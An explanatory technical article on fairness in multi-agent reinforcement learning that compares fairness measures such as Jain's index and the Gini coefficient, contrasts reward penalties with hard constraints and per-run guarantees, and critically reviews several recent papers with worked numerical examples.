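# Fairness incentives and fairness guarantees in multi-agent learning

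## Agents, fairness measures and what counts as a guarantee

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, usually programs or robots, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, collects numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Suppose three agents share a job of twelve tasks that must be done one after another, and one agent works faster than the other two. If the reward depends only on how soon the job ends, the best plan is for the fast agent to do all twelve tasks, and the agents will tend to learn that plan. The survey *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes the same tendency in teams of people and robots. A learner that assigns the work estimates how well each worker performs, then gives the best one as many tasks as possible, which can burn that worker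 out and make the others lose trust in the system.

Most remedies give the agents extra reward for sharing more evenly. Whether this reward makes the outcome fair is a separate question from whether anyone can guarantee that it will.

### The Markov game

The usual model for such a team is the Markov game. Littman (1994) argued for it in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because the older single-agent model can treat other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. A Markov game has a set of states, which are the situations the environment can be in, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step, all the agents' choices together form a joint action. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, and the agents receive their rewards.

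An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, often by assigning a probability to each. A joint policy covers all the agents. The return is the total reward that an agent or a team collects in an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Many authors discount the return by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

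Agents can share one reward or each receive their own, and this determines what can be unfair. In *AdaFair-MARL*, Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025) simulate three agents that resuscitate a patient and share a single team reward. Their returns are identical, so only the work can be uneven. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) give each agent its own reward, so the returns themselves can differ.

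Cooperative teams mostly learn through centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach. During training, typically in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts on its own history of observations, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. This matters for fairness because a deployed agent may not know how much work its teammates have done, even though the training algorithm can count it.

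### Measuring an unequal division

A fairness measure turns a division of reward or work into a single number. It measures how the total is split, not how large it is, as *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) states explicitly. A team can therefore have a very poor total and still divide it equally.

Before applying a fairness formula, someone has to choose which quantity to measure. *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* (Jain, Chiu and Hawe, 1984) separates this choice from the formula and shows why it matters with a network example. Several users send data along one path, and each has a limit on how many packets it may have in transit. They all wait equally long for a response whatever their limits are, so the network is perfectly fair by response time. But throughput rises with the limits, so the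 same network can be very unfair by throughput. Where users have unequal claims, for example because one pays twice as much, the paper divides each user's allocation by their claim before applying the formula. Ekpo and colleagues count completed tasks and leave out movement and idle steps, so an agent that spends the whole episode walking counts as having done nothing.

The formula that Jain and colleagues proposed is now known as Jain's index. For non-negative amounts x₁ to xₙ it is

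J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²)).

If the three agents complete 6, 4 and 2 tasks, the squared sum is 144 and the squares add up to 56, so J = 144 / (3 × 56), or about 0.86. Equal shares give 1, and the lowest possible value is 1/n. This is because the numerator, multiplied out, is the sum of the squares plus twice the product of each pair of amounts. Those products cannot be negative, so the numerator is at least as large as the sum of the squares. J equals 1/n only when every product is zero, which means that one agent has everything. With three agents, an index of 0.33 therefore means that one agent did all the work. Jain and colleagues derive this minimum, although their abstract gives the range as 0 to 1. Ekpo and colleagues describe 0 as the most unfair value, which no team of three can reach.

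When k out of n agents share equally and the rest get nothing, the index is k/n. This is easy to interpret in a small team, but in a large one the index can be high even when an agent is left out. If nine of ten agents share equally and the tenth receives nothing, the index is 0.9. A fairness threshold, written τ, is the lowest value that counts as acceptable. Even a threshold that sounds strict can allow large differences between agents. A division into 6, 4 and 2 passes at τ = 0.85, although one agent does three times the work of another. Conversely, Jain and colleagues prove that if no user gets more than K times what any other gets, the index is at least 4K/(K + 1)², which is 0.75 for K = 3.

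The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, instead falls as returns become more equal, reaching 0 when they are all the same. It is the sum of the absolute differences |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2n times the total. For returns of 6, 4 and 2, the differences are 2, 4 and 2, each counted twice, so the coefficient is 16 / (2 × 3 × 12) ≈ 0.22. When one agent has everything, it is 1 − 1/n. The generalised Gini welfare function, which Reuel and Ma describe, can be confused with the coefficient because of its name. It sorts the agents from worst off to best off and adds up their returns with fixed weights. It goes up when everybody earns more, so unlike the coefficient it mixes fairness with the size of the total.

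Another measure of fairness is the worst-off agent's return. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi illustrate it with two players who want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings. Whoever leads picks the outing and gets 2, while the other gets 1. Over two rounds, the worst-off player gets a total of 2 if the same player leads both times and 3 if they take turns. Only the lowest return affects the measure, so returns of 2, 2 and 2 score the same as returns of 2, 4 and 6. When the agents divide a burden instead of a reward, the worst-off agent is the one with the largest share.

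The gap between groups compares sets of agents, or sets of the people they serve. In a version that Reuel and Ma give from research on service robots, the gap is the difference between the probability that a robot responds to someone in a group and the probability that it responds to someone outside it. A robot that answers 90% of requests from one group and 70% from everyone else has a gap of 0.2. The same calculation works on average returns, but it does not measure inequality within a group. If one pair of agents earns 10 and 0 and another pair earns 5 and 5, both pairs average 5, so the gap is zero.

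For the twelve tasks, with one unit of reward to whoever completes each task, the measures for individual agents compare as follows.

| Division | Jain's index | Gini coefficient | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

The worst-off return does not distinguish one idle agent from two, while the other measures do.

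### Rewarding fairness and requiring it

A soft incentive adds fairness to what the agents maximise. Write R(π) for the expected team return of a joint policy π and F(π) for its fairness. The agents then look for the policy with the highest value of

R(π) + λ × F(π),

where λ, the penalty weight, sets how much fairness counts against task reward. The added term is a fairness penalty, since raising the score of equal outcomes amounts to lowering that of unequal ones. In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) the weight lies between 0 and 1 and sets the relative importance of efficiency and fairness.

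A hard constraint leaves the objective alone and removes unfair policies from those allowed: maximise R(π) subject to F(π) ≥ τ. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define constrained learning in just this way, as a search for the highest return inside the feasible set. (Usage varies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) reserves "hard" for limits that apply at every single step.)

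An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the plan in which one agent does everything earns 10, the even split earns 7, and Jain's index measures fairness. At λ = 3, the one-agent plan scores 10 + 1 = 11 and the even split scores 7 + 3 = 10, so the agents learn the unfair plan despite the fairness term. At λ = 6, the scores are 12 and 13, and the even split wins. But if the one-agent plan earns 20, a weight of 6 is too small, because the scores are then 22 and 13. A constraint with τ = 0.85 excludes the one-agent plan no matter how much it earns. Reuel and Ma make a similar point about fairness measures inside the reward function, which let the reward take account of fairness but don't let the programmer precisely control how fair the outcome is.

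A fairness constraint defines the problem to be solved, but a learning algorithm may fail to solve it. People often confuse three questions: whether training aims at fairness, whether the resulting policy is fair, and whether anyone can show that it is fair. The answers can differ. Agents trained without a fairness term may still settle into an even split because different tasks happen to lie near different agents. Training with an explicit constraint may stop at a policy that violates it. A policy may also be fair without anyone having evidence that it is.

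The work of Ekpo and colleagues illustrates all three. Their algorithm trains the hospital agents towards a threshold on Jain's index, so training aims at fairness. Their optimality theorem assumes that the problem is convex, which roughly means that a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They acknowledge that neural network policies typically break this assumption, so the theorem does not establish that the trained policy is fair. They test this by running the trained policy and counting the episodes that reach the threshold. Their algorithm listing nevertheless describes the output as a policy that satisfies the threshold "with high probability", which the theorem does not support.

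A fairness guarantee needs the support of a certificate, which is a checkable argument or test showing that a given policy meets a given threshold under stated assumptions. The certificate may be a mathematical proof or a statistical test on fresh runs with a stated chance of error. It can cover a policy that nobody trained for fairness, because how the policy was produced does not matter. For the same reason, a penalty or constraint in training is not a certificate.

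### How strong a guarantee can be

Let F now stand for the fairness measure in a single run. Under an average guarantee, the expected value of F over many runs is at least τ. Under a per-run guarantee, F ≥ τ holds for each run, either with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate, or with probability one. Wachi and colleagues catalogue the corresponding safety guarantees: a limit on expected total cost, a limit on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, and limits that hold with probability one.

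Fairness of the agents' average shares is a weaker promise than all of these, and it is easy to mistake for an average guarantee. Suppose a lottery before each run picks one of the three agents to do all twelve tasks. Each agent's average share is 4, and Jain's index of the average shares is 1. But the index in every run is 1/3, so its average is also 1/3. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (Chen and Long, 2026) makes the same observation about a rule that gives all the goods to one randomly chosen agent. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) has a version with two agents and two items, where the winner takes both although each agent could have had one.

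What a fairness measure guarantees depends on whether one scores the average returns across runs or scores each run and then averages the scores. *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* (2024) bases the choice on purpose, scoring each run if a single execution matters and the averages if only average performance does. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi apply their measure to expected returns, so they average first. For workloads, that seems too lenient to mean much, since an exhausted agent gets no relief from the chance that the lottery might have picked another.

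Even a true guarantee of average fairness allows unfair runs. For example, if three agents share perfectly in 77.5% of runs and one agent does everything in the other 22.5%, they still meet a guarantee that Jain's index averages 0.85. A guarantee about the probability of fair runs, however, does imply one about the average. Chen and Long show that if fairness reaches a level α with probability at least 1 − δ, its average is at least (1 − δ) × α.

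*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a single-agent example of the same looseness. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the episode. Under a limit of five units of damage on average, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. The damage then varies widely, and about a third of episodes exceed five units. Under a limit of five units in every episode, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. The agent has to keep count to do this, because the only policy that ignores the past and respects the limit is one that never goes left.

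Fairness in every run will often require a similar memory of who has done what. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi use a mediator, a central learner that chooses which agent leads at each step, and give it this memory by including the agents' accumulated rewards in its observations. Agents that act separately on local information may have no such record.

Chen and Long study rules that must assign each good as it arrives, without knowing what comes next. Their results concern allocation rules, not learning agents, and assume the worst possible sequence of goods. No rule can guarantee any positive fraction of their fairness standards in every outcome. One standard requires that no agent prefer another's bundle once a single good is removed from it. For three agents, no rule can guarantee even a small fraction of that standard with probability above 2/3. A milder standard requires that each agent would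 reach a proportional share if given one extra good. When there are many agents, Chen and Long's rule achieves about 38% of this standard with probability close to one.

A per-run guarantee about workload must also specify when fairness is measured, most naturally at the end of the episode. With three agents, no policy can keep the fairness of accumulated work at or above a threshold τ > 1/3 at every step unless several agents finish their first tasks at the same instant. Otherwise, after the first completed task, one agent has completed one task and the others none, so Jain's index is 1/3.

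Every guarantee also rests on assumptions about the environment. A result from a simulator carries over to a real ward only if the ward behaves like the simulator in the respects that affect who does the work. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots under limits such as a maximum probability of collision per episode. They prove a bound on how far the policies can exceed the limit during training, but report that their own robot experiments do not meet some of the proof's assumptions. Because the algorithm learns from random episodes, the bound itself holds only with some probability, which is separate from the probability of a collision in an episode. A fairness promise based on sampled runs likewise involves both a failure rate per run and a level of confidence in that rate.

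Assumptions about the other agents arise only in the multi-agent case. Fairness is a property of the joint policy, so evidence about one joint policy no longer applies when any agent in it changes. If the fast agent keeps learning after the test, or an operator replaces it with a faster model, all three agents' shares can change even if the other two behave as before.

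## How fairness is written into the learning objective

A fairness term can change the reward each agent receives during training, the formula the learning algorithm optimises, or how the agents' returns combine into a team score.

### Penalties in each agent's reward

One early design comes from behavioural economics. Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people dislike both having less than others and having more. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this model into a reward for learning agents. When n agents earn r₁ to rₙ, agent i receives

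uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(n − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The weight a sets the penalty for being behind, and b sets the penalty for being ahead. With rewards of 6, 4 and 2, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the middle agent is 2 behind one agent and 2 ahead of the other. It loses 1 for being behind and 0.5 for being ahead, which leaves it with 2.5. The leading agent ends up with 4.5 and the last agent with −1. The formula discourages inequality but doesn't rule it out. If the leading agent takes one more unit of reward that nobody else would have had, its score still rises by 1 − b.

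In a game with many steps, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step means little. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals. At each step, an agent's running total is its latest reward plus d times its previous total, where d is below 1 so that older rewards count for less. Every agent observes these totals and learns to maximise its own discounted sum of u. An apple collected now keeps counting towards the agent's lead for many steps. At d = 0.95 it adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 units in all. This may be why Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with b as small as 0.05 (and a = 5).

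They aimed for cooperation and tested for it in two games with five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. When agents were averse to being ahead, two of the five regularly cleaned, and the group earned much more. But the penalty is based on how many apples each agent gets, not how much it cleans, so it does not directly address who does the work. It also works only if most of the group has the aversion, because selfish agents exploit those who do.

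In Harvest, apples grow back only where enough others remain nearby. Agents could fine each other, which took 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. A single agent averse to earning less than others stopped the group from stripping the orchard by fining those who took too much. The group gained from the longer-lasting apples but lost a large part of that gain to fines.

### Penalties on gaps between groups

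La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, put the penalty into the learning algorithm's objective instead. They start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and call their version Fair-PPO. It compares agents, or the people they serve, who differ in a sensitive attribute such as slow movement. The penalty can use any of three definitions of fairness:

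- Demographic parity requires the average expected return to be the same with and without the attribute.
- Counterfactual fairness requires every agent's expected return to stay the same when the attribute flips for everyone.
- Conditional statistical parity requires equal averages within each subgroup that shares some legitimate attribute, such as a patient's medical priority.

For demographic parity, the agents maximise

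PPO objective − λ × (p × |G₁ − G₀| + q × |V₁ − V₀|).

G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average total rewards in the last episode. V₁ and V₀ are average estimates of the rewards still to come, which PPO already computes with a second network called the critic. The weights p and q set how much past and expected gaps between the groups count.

Demographic parity, the definition behind the penalty, concerns expected returns, so two groups that take turns being far ahead satisfy it. The penalty, however, uses the gap in each episode, so it applies to these groups every time. The formula also leaves unclear how the past gap influences the policy. By the time the algorithm computes a gradient, the past gap is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number leaves the gradient unchanged. The program would have to feed the gap into the agents' rewards or use it in some other way that the formula does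 not show. The expected gap depends on the critic's adjustable parameters, so training could shrink it by changing the critic's estimates without bringing the groups' actual rewards closer together.

La Malfa and colleagues tried 25 combinations of p and q in two environments. In Allelopathic Harvest, agents who prefer red or blue berries compete to spread their own colour, and half the agents on each side can move only every other turn. An earlier version of the paper under the same title, by La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports how fairness affected each group's reward. The disparity fell by up to 50–60% compared with plain PPO. But in the four fairest settings for demographic parity, the faster agents lost 45–56% of their reward, and the slower agents, whom the penalty should help, lost 44–53%. Since an absolute gap halves when everyone's reward halves, much of the improvement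 may reflect lower rewards for both groups. The counterfactual penalty did not always reduce rewards, and two of its four fairest settings raised them for both groups.

The other environment, HospitalSim, simulates a day with 300 patients. Three agents assign patients to wards, send escorts to those who need help moving, and shift doctors between wards. Fairness here concerns the patients, some of whom have a physical impairment. La Malfa and colleagues compare Fair-PPO with two other fairness methods, FEN and SOTO. In FEN, each agent has a controller that switches it between pursuing its own reward and helping to make outcomes more equal. SOTO maximises a welfare function, a design explained below.

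| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, p = 0.5, q = 0.25 | 69 | 5.31 |
| Fair-PPO, p = 0.25, q = 0.5 | 106 | 6.62 |
| PPO | 106 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, p = 0.25, q = 0.25 | 106 | 6.98 |
| SOTO | 240 | 9.10 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.76 |

The fairest setting of Fair-PPO narrows the gap by 22% but treats 35% fewer patients than PPO. Another setting is slightly less fair than PPO despite the penalty. SOTO treats more than twice as many patients as PPO with a gap only a third larger, so it looks fairer than any version of Fair-PPO relative to the number of patients treated. All the methods perform poorly at the task, sending 49% to 62% of patients to the wrong ward.

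The figures are also hard to compare. In separate results by patient priority, plain PPO treats 64 patients a day, fewer than under the fairest setting in the table. La Malfa and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 106 to 69 is due to the penalty. In those results, Fair-PPO clearly narrows the gap only among low-priority patients, from 8.10 to about 7.5.

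### Welfare functions that favour the worse off

A welfare function replaces the total return with a score that counts gains to the worse off more heavily. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask three things of it. It must not matter which user gets which return. Moving reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one must raise the score, as long as the transfer is smaller than the difference between them. And the score must rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. The generalised Gini function meets these conditions if its weights fall strictly from the worst off to the best off. So does α-fairness, which for positive expected returns R₁ to Rₙ has the form

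W = Σᵢ Rᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σᵢ log Rᵢ when α = 1.

During training, the algorithm estimates each user's return, converts it into a weight (Rᵢ^(−α) for α-fairness), and multiplies the learning signal for that user's reward by this weight. At α = 1, an extra unit for a user with a return of 2 counts three times as much as one for a user with a return of 6, and at α = 2 it counts nine times as much. The agents maximise W alone, with no separate penalty weight, although α plays a similar role. The α-fairness function cannot handle negative returns, so Zimmer and colleagues could not use it in their traffic and data-centre experiments.

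No value of α guarantees a minimum level of equality. At α = 1, W is higher for returns of 1, 1 and 100 than for returns of 4, 4 and 4, because the sum of the logarithms is log 100 for the first and log 64 for the second. Jain's index is 0.35 for the first division and 1 for the second. A high enough α reverses this ranking, but returns of 5, 5 and 1,000 rank above 4, 4 and 4 at every α, because everyone gains. That may well be the better outcome, but it fails any requirement that Jain's index reach 0.85. Since W is calculated from expected returns, it is also the same for the lottery over who does all twelve tasks as for an even split.

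Zimmer and colleagues propose SOTO, a method that gives each agent two policies. The first is trained to maximise the agent's own return. The second takes the first policy's output as an input and is trained to maximise W. Agents mostly follow the first policy in early episodes and stop using it directly halfway through training. The reasoning is that an agent must learn to obtain rewards before it can learn to share them. After training, agents send estimates of their returns to their neighbours, which partly solves the problem that an agent acting alone cannot tell which others have lower returns.

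Zimmer and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that training brings the welfare score W close to its best value, with a gap that depends on estimation errors. The theorem does not establish any level of equality. They also call the problem convex because W is a concave function of the returns, but the returns are not generally concave functions of a neural network's parameters.

Training can miss the fair solution even when it scores higher under W. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran SOTO on a task in which four agents share one server. With the generalised Gini function, the agents kept the server busy 99% of the time, but the best-off agent's average utility was 0.98 and the worst-off agent's was 0.00. An even split of the same total would have scored higher, so the problem was in the learning, not the objective.

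Increasing the aversion to inequality usually makes outcomes more equal, but not always. In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), raising α, which controls this aversion, mostly lowered the Gini coefficient in versions of Harvest and Cleanup. One algorithm was an exception in Harvest at α = 1.5, which the paper attributes to difficult tuning.

Researchers have also studied how quickly agents can learn to maximise such functions in an unknown environment. Nguyen and colleagues report that Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2024) proved sublinear regret for objectives that put the worst-off agent first. Regret is the total shortfall from the best possible score over all episodes. If it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. This guarantees that the agents' average score approaches the best the environment allows, but their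 returns at that score may still be unequal.

Other methods leave the objective unchanged. Some make interchangeable agents behave symmetrically, while *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* changes the learning step. Each agent computes one gradient for its own return and another for the team's average. If the gradients conflict, the agent follows the one for whichever value is lower, after removing the part that would harm the other. According to the paper's theorem, all returns converge to the same value if such conflicts keep recurring. The stated assumptions seem too weak to guarantee this. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, removing the harmful part leaves nothing, and the agent stops learning. The conflict then recurs at every step while the returns stay unequal.

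### Fairness scores from a language model

All the designs so far need a formula for fairness. Jadhav, Sevak and colleagues (2025), in *FairMarket-RL*, ask a language model for a judgement instead. Their agents trade electricity: sellers post prices and quantities, and buyers then choose among the offers. After each episode, the program sends the model a summary of prices, sales, profits and unmet demand. The model returns a score from 0 to 1 for how fairly each buyer fared, and another for fairness between the sellers. Each buyer's reward goes up by its own score times a weight. A seller receives

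profit − penalties for unmet demand and unsold stock + λ₁w₁ × (average buyer score) + λ₂w₂ × (seller score) × (its share of sales).

The constants w₁ and w₂ set the size of the bonuses. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ start at zero and rise during training, so that agents learn to trade profitably before fairness counts fully.

The last term gives a seller more of the fairness bonus when it sells more, so it can reward unequal sales. Suppose two sellers split sales equally and the model scores this 0.9. Each then gets 0.45 times the weight. If one seller raises its share to 80% and the score drops to 0.6, that seller gets 0.48 times the weight. Whether a seller gains this way depends on how sharply the score falls as sales become less equal, which the formula does not specify.

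Jadhav and colleagues tested the method with two sellers and one buyer. Over the last 2,000 of 20,000 training episodes, the average scores were 0.88 for the buyer and 0.87 between sellers. Without the fairness bonuses, the scores were about 0.35 to 0.40, and one seller earned roughly 35% more than the other. The bonuses clearly changed the scores, but the agents were trained on these same scores and could have learned to get high scores from the model without trading more fairly. Sales shares and profit margins are better evidence because they do not depend on the model's scoring. Both met their targets. Neither seller made more than 57% of sales, and margins were 24–26%.

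Another result does not fit the set-up. Jadhav and colleagues report that the sellers met the buyer's full demand in 92.1% of episodes. One seller starts with 8–25 units, the other starts with 10–30, and the buyer wants 20–50. If the program draws these numbers independently and uniformly, the sellers have enough stock in only about 56% of episodes. The 92.1% figure may measure something else, such as the share of demand met.

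### A claimed fairness bound

*EcoFair-CH-MARL* (Alqithami, 2026), whose full title includes the phrase "fairness guarantees", is one of the few papers that claim to prove fairness for agents trained with a penalty. The system routes cargo ships under a cap on total emissions while trying to spread costs evenly across the fleet. It subtracts β × φ from each ship's reward, where φ measures how unequally the ships have shared the costs so far, for example by the Gini coefficient. The weight β either follows a fixed schedule or grows while φ exceeds a target ζ.

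The abstract claims a bound on fairness as well as on emissions. The corresponding proposition states that the total amount by which φ exceeds ζ over T steps grows no faster than the square root of T, so the average excess per step would shrink towards zero in long runs.

Alqithami only sketches the supporting argument, referring to the sketch for the emissions bound, which applies standard results from convex optimisation. Those results do not cover the neural-network policies that the system trains. The proposition also fails as stated, because it assumes only that costs are bounded and that φ changes smoothly with them. If one ship in a fleet has to bear all the costs whatever anybody does, φ exceeds a strict target by the same amount at every step, and the total excess grows in proportion to T, not to its square root. A valid theorem would have to assume at least that a fair policy exists.

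Even a correct bound of this form would reveal little about the experiments, which last 50 steps. The Gini coefficient never exceeds 1, so the total excess cannot be more than 50. The bound is an unspecified constant times √50, or about 7, so it adds nothing if the constant is larger than about 7.

The experiments show less inequality than two other fairness methods. With 50 ships and 16 ports, the Gini coefficient of costs averaged 0.124, compared with 0.225 for SOTO and 0.292 for FEN. But the standard deviation across runs was 0.143, larger than the 0.124 average, and Alqithami gives no value of ζ to judge these numbers against. The abstract also reports up to 15% lower emissions, although the paper states that the experiment's emissions logs are missing.

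### Equal because everyone is worse off

Another result from the shipping experiments points to a fault in the measure. When Alqithami combined the same fairness penalty with QMIX, a different learning algorithm, the Gini coefficient was exactly 0, but the return was the worst of any method, at −1,623 compared with −989 for the main version. Alqithami calls this behaviour degenerate and suggests that the costs collapsed to a single value.

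Jain's index and the Gini coefficient ignore the size of the total, so a team can become "fairer" by harming its better-off members without helping anyone else. Philosophers call this levelling down. Zimmer and colleagues point out that, without a concern for efficiency, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100.

Penalties and constraints share this problem. Suppose the only possible outcomes for two agents are returns of 10 and 2 or returns of 2 and 2. Jain's index is 0.69 for the first outcome and 1 for the second. A penalty weight above 26 makes the second outcome score higher, although one agent loses 8 and the other gains nothing. A constraint with τ = 0.85 requires the second outcome. The constraint selects the highest-return policy that is fair enough, so it levels down only when no better policy meets the threshold. A strong penalty has the same effect, but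 with either method, training may stop at a worse solution than necessary.

Hughes and colleagues observed deliberate levelling down in a small test game. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one starts with twice as many. The poorer agent can press a button that destroys the other's remaining apples. Agents averse to being behind pressed it, while selfish agents never did because they had nothing to gain.

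Poor performance can also look like fairness. In the server task of Nguyen and colleagues, agents that acted at random got roughly equal shares, with a standard deviation of 26% of the mean. Together they used only 16% of the server's time, and the best-off agent got about 5%.

Welfare functions like those Zimmer and colleagues use avoid the problem, because they always rank returns of 10 and 2 above returns of 2 and 2. But as shown above, they allow extreme inequality when it makes everyone a little better off. One way to combine the two concerns is to require a minimum return for every agent instead of a minimum index. Cutting the returns of better-off agents does not help meet this minimum.

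### Hiding which agent loses

A single number also doesn't show who is worse off. Jain's index is 0.86 for shares of 6, 4 and 2, whichever agent gets which share. Suppose three agents divide work this way in each of three runs. Their totals are 18, 12 and 6 if each agent keeps the same share, but 12 each if they rotate. The index is 0.86 in every run either way, so even a guarantee that holds in each run doesn't distinguish a team that takes turns from one that always gives the same agent the most work. Absolute gaps between groups have a similar limitation. Fair-PPO's penalty, for example, is equally large whichever group is behind.

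Nguyen and colleagues argue that common inequality measures therefore miss what someone correcting an unfair outcome would need to know. Their example has four allocations with similar scores on Jain's index, the Gini coefficient and three other measures. In some of them, many agents are slightly away from the average, while in others a few agents are very far from it. They propose a measure that starts with a tolerance band around the average, for instance 20% either way. An agent's excess eᵢ is the distance by which its outcome lies outside the band, or zero if it lies inside. The measure, called the minimum reallocation of excess, is

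H = ½ × Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|,

where ē is the average excess. Training then maximises return while keeping the expected value of H, divided by the number of agents, below a limit.

This is a weaker fix than it seems, because the excess ignores direction, so an agent far below the average counts the same as one far above it. Two agents are always equally far from their average, so H is zero for every division between them, including 10 and 0. In larger teams, H can rise when returns become more equal. With a 20% band, returns of 10, 10, 0 and 0 give every agent an excess of 4, so H is again zero. If one of the rich agents gives 1 unit to one of the poor agents, the excesses become 4, 3, 3 and 4, and H rises to 1. This contradicts the paper's claim that such transfers never increase H.

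H itself also doesn't identify any agent, since swapping the agents' outcomes leaves it unchanged. But H is computed from a list of excesses that does identify them, and Nguyen and colleagues use that list to direct the penalty at particular agents during training. They report that adding their method to existing algorithms reduced H by about 20–60% while roughly maintaining returns. On the server task, though, their improved version of SOTO still left the worst-off agent with an average utility of 0.00 and the best-off one with 0.85.

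Detecting an agent that always loses requires keeping a separate total for each agent over many runs. A requirement can then apply to each total, for example that no agent does more than 40% of the work over a month. This treats taking turns as fair and a permanent burden as unfair. It still allows exhausting single days, so a team that also wants to prevent those needs a limit on each run.

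## When a fixed penalty leaves the outcome unfair, and when it works

A large enough penalty weight can move agents away from a very unequal outcome, but not necessarily to the best outcome that the requirement permits. Suppose two agents can reach three outcomes, each written as a pair of returns, one for each agent.

| Outcome | Total reward | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| A = (14, 0) | 14 | 0.5 |
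| B = (4, 4) | 8 | 1 |
| C = (6, 3) | 9 | 0.9 |

Every run must have an index of at least 0.85. This rules out A, and C earns more than B, so C is the best permitted outcome.

Suppose the agents maximise the total reward plus λ times the index. A scores 14 + 0.5λ, B scores 8 + λ, and C scores 9 + 0.9λ. A wins when λ is below 12, and B wins when it is above 12. C never wins, because it beats A only if λ is above 12.5 and beats B only if λ is below 10. Someone who tries different values of λ sees the agents jump from giving one of them everything to an even split, and might conclude that there is no option in between.

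### An exchange rate, not a level of fairness

The weight λ sets how much reward a gain in fairness is worth. At λ = 12, the agents will give up 0.1 of the index for anything more than 1.2 units of reward. The threshold of 0.85 does not affect this trade-off. Adding it to the formula, as λ × (index − 0.85), would subtract the same 0.85λ from every outcome and leave their ranking unchanged. If the requirement rises to 0.95, the best permitted outcome changes from C to B, but the agents behave as before.

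The exchange rate also depends on the units of reward. Suppose the designer gives two points per task instead of one, so that the outcomes become (28, 0), (8, 8) and (12, 6). Jain's index ignores scale, so it stays the same for each outcome. But the switch from A to B moves from λ = 12 to λ = 24. A weight of 20, which used to produce the even split, now produces A, where one agent gets all the reward, because A scores 38 and B scores 36.

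### Why every weight can miss the best fair outcome

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain when fixed weights fail in deep learning generally, without focusing on teams of agents. They criticize the common practice of adding a non-negotiable requirement to the objective with a fixed weight.

The problem is easier to see if the three outcomes are plotted on a graph, with the index on the horizontal axis and the total reward on the vertical axis. Maximising the weighted sum is like lowering a straight line with slope −λ from above until it touches an outcome. At C's index of 0.9, the line through A and B has a height of 9.2, but C's total is only 9, so any line lowered from above touches A or B first. If C were slightly better, say (6.2, 3.1) with a total of 9.3, it would lie above the line through A and B, and any weight between 11.75 and 13 would select it.

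A fixed weight can work when the whole trade-off curve bulges outwards. Suppose the agents can reach any fairness index J from 0.5 to 1, and the highest total reward at each J is 14 − 24 × (J − 0.5)². The first steps towards equality reduce total reward only slightly, and later steps reduce it more. If the agents maximise total reward plus λJ, they choose J = 0.5 + λ/48, so a weight of λ = 16.8 gives exactly 0.85.

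Ramirez and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the functions for task loss and for the requirement are convex, the best permitted solution also minimises a weighted sum, provided that the weight equals the Lagrange multiplier, which is the rate at which the best achievable reward falls as the requirement tightens. In the example, raising the requirement from 0.85 to 0.86 lowers the best achievable reward by about 0.17, which matches the weight of 16.8. But designers rarely know this rate before they have solved the problem. The rate also depends on the units of reward. If all rewards double, a weight of 16.8 gives an index of only 0.675.

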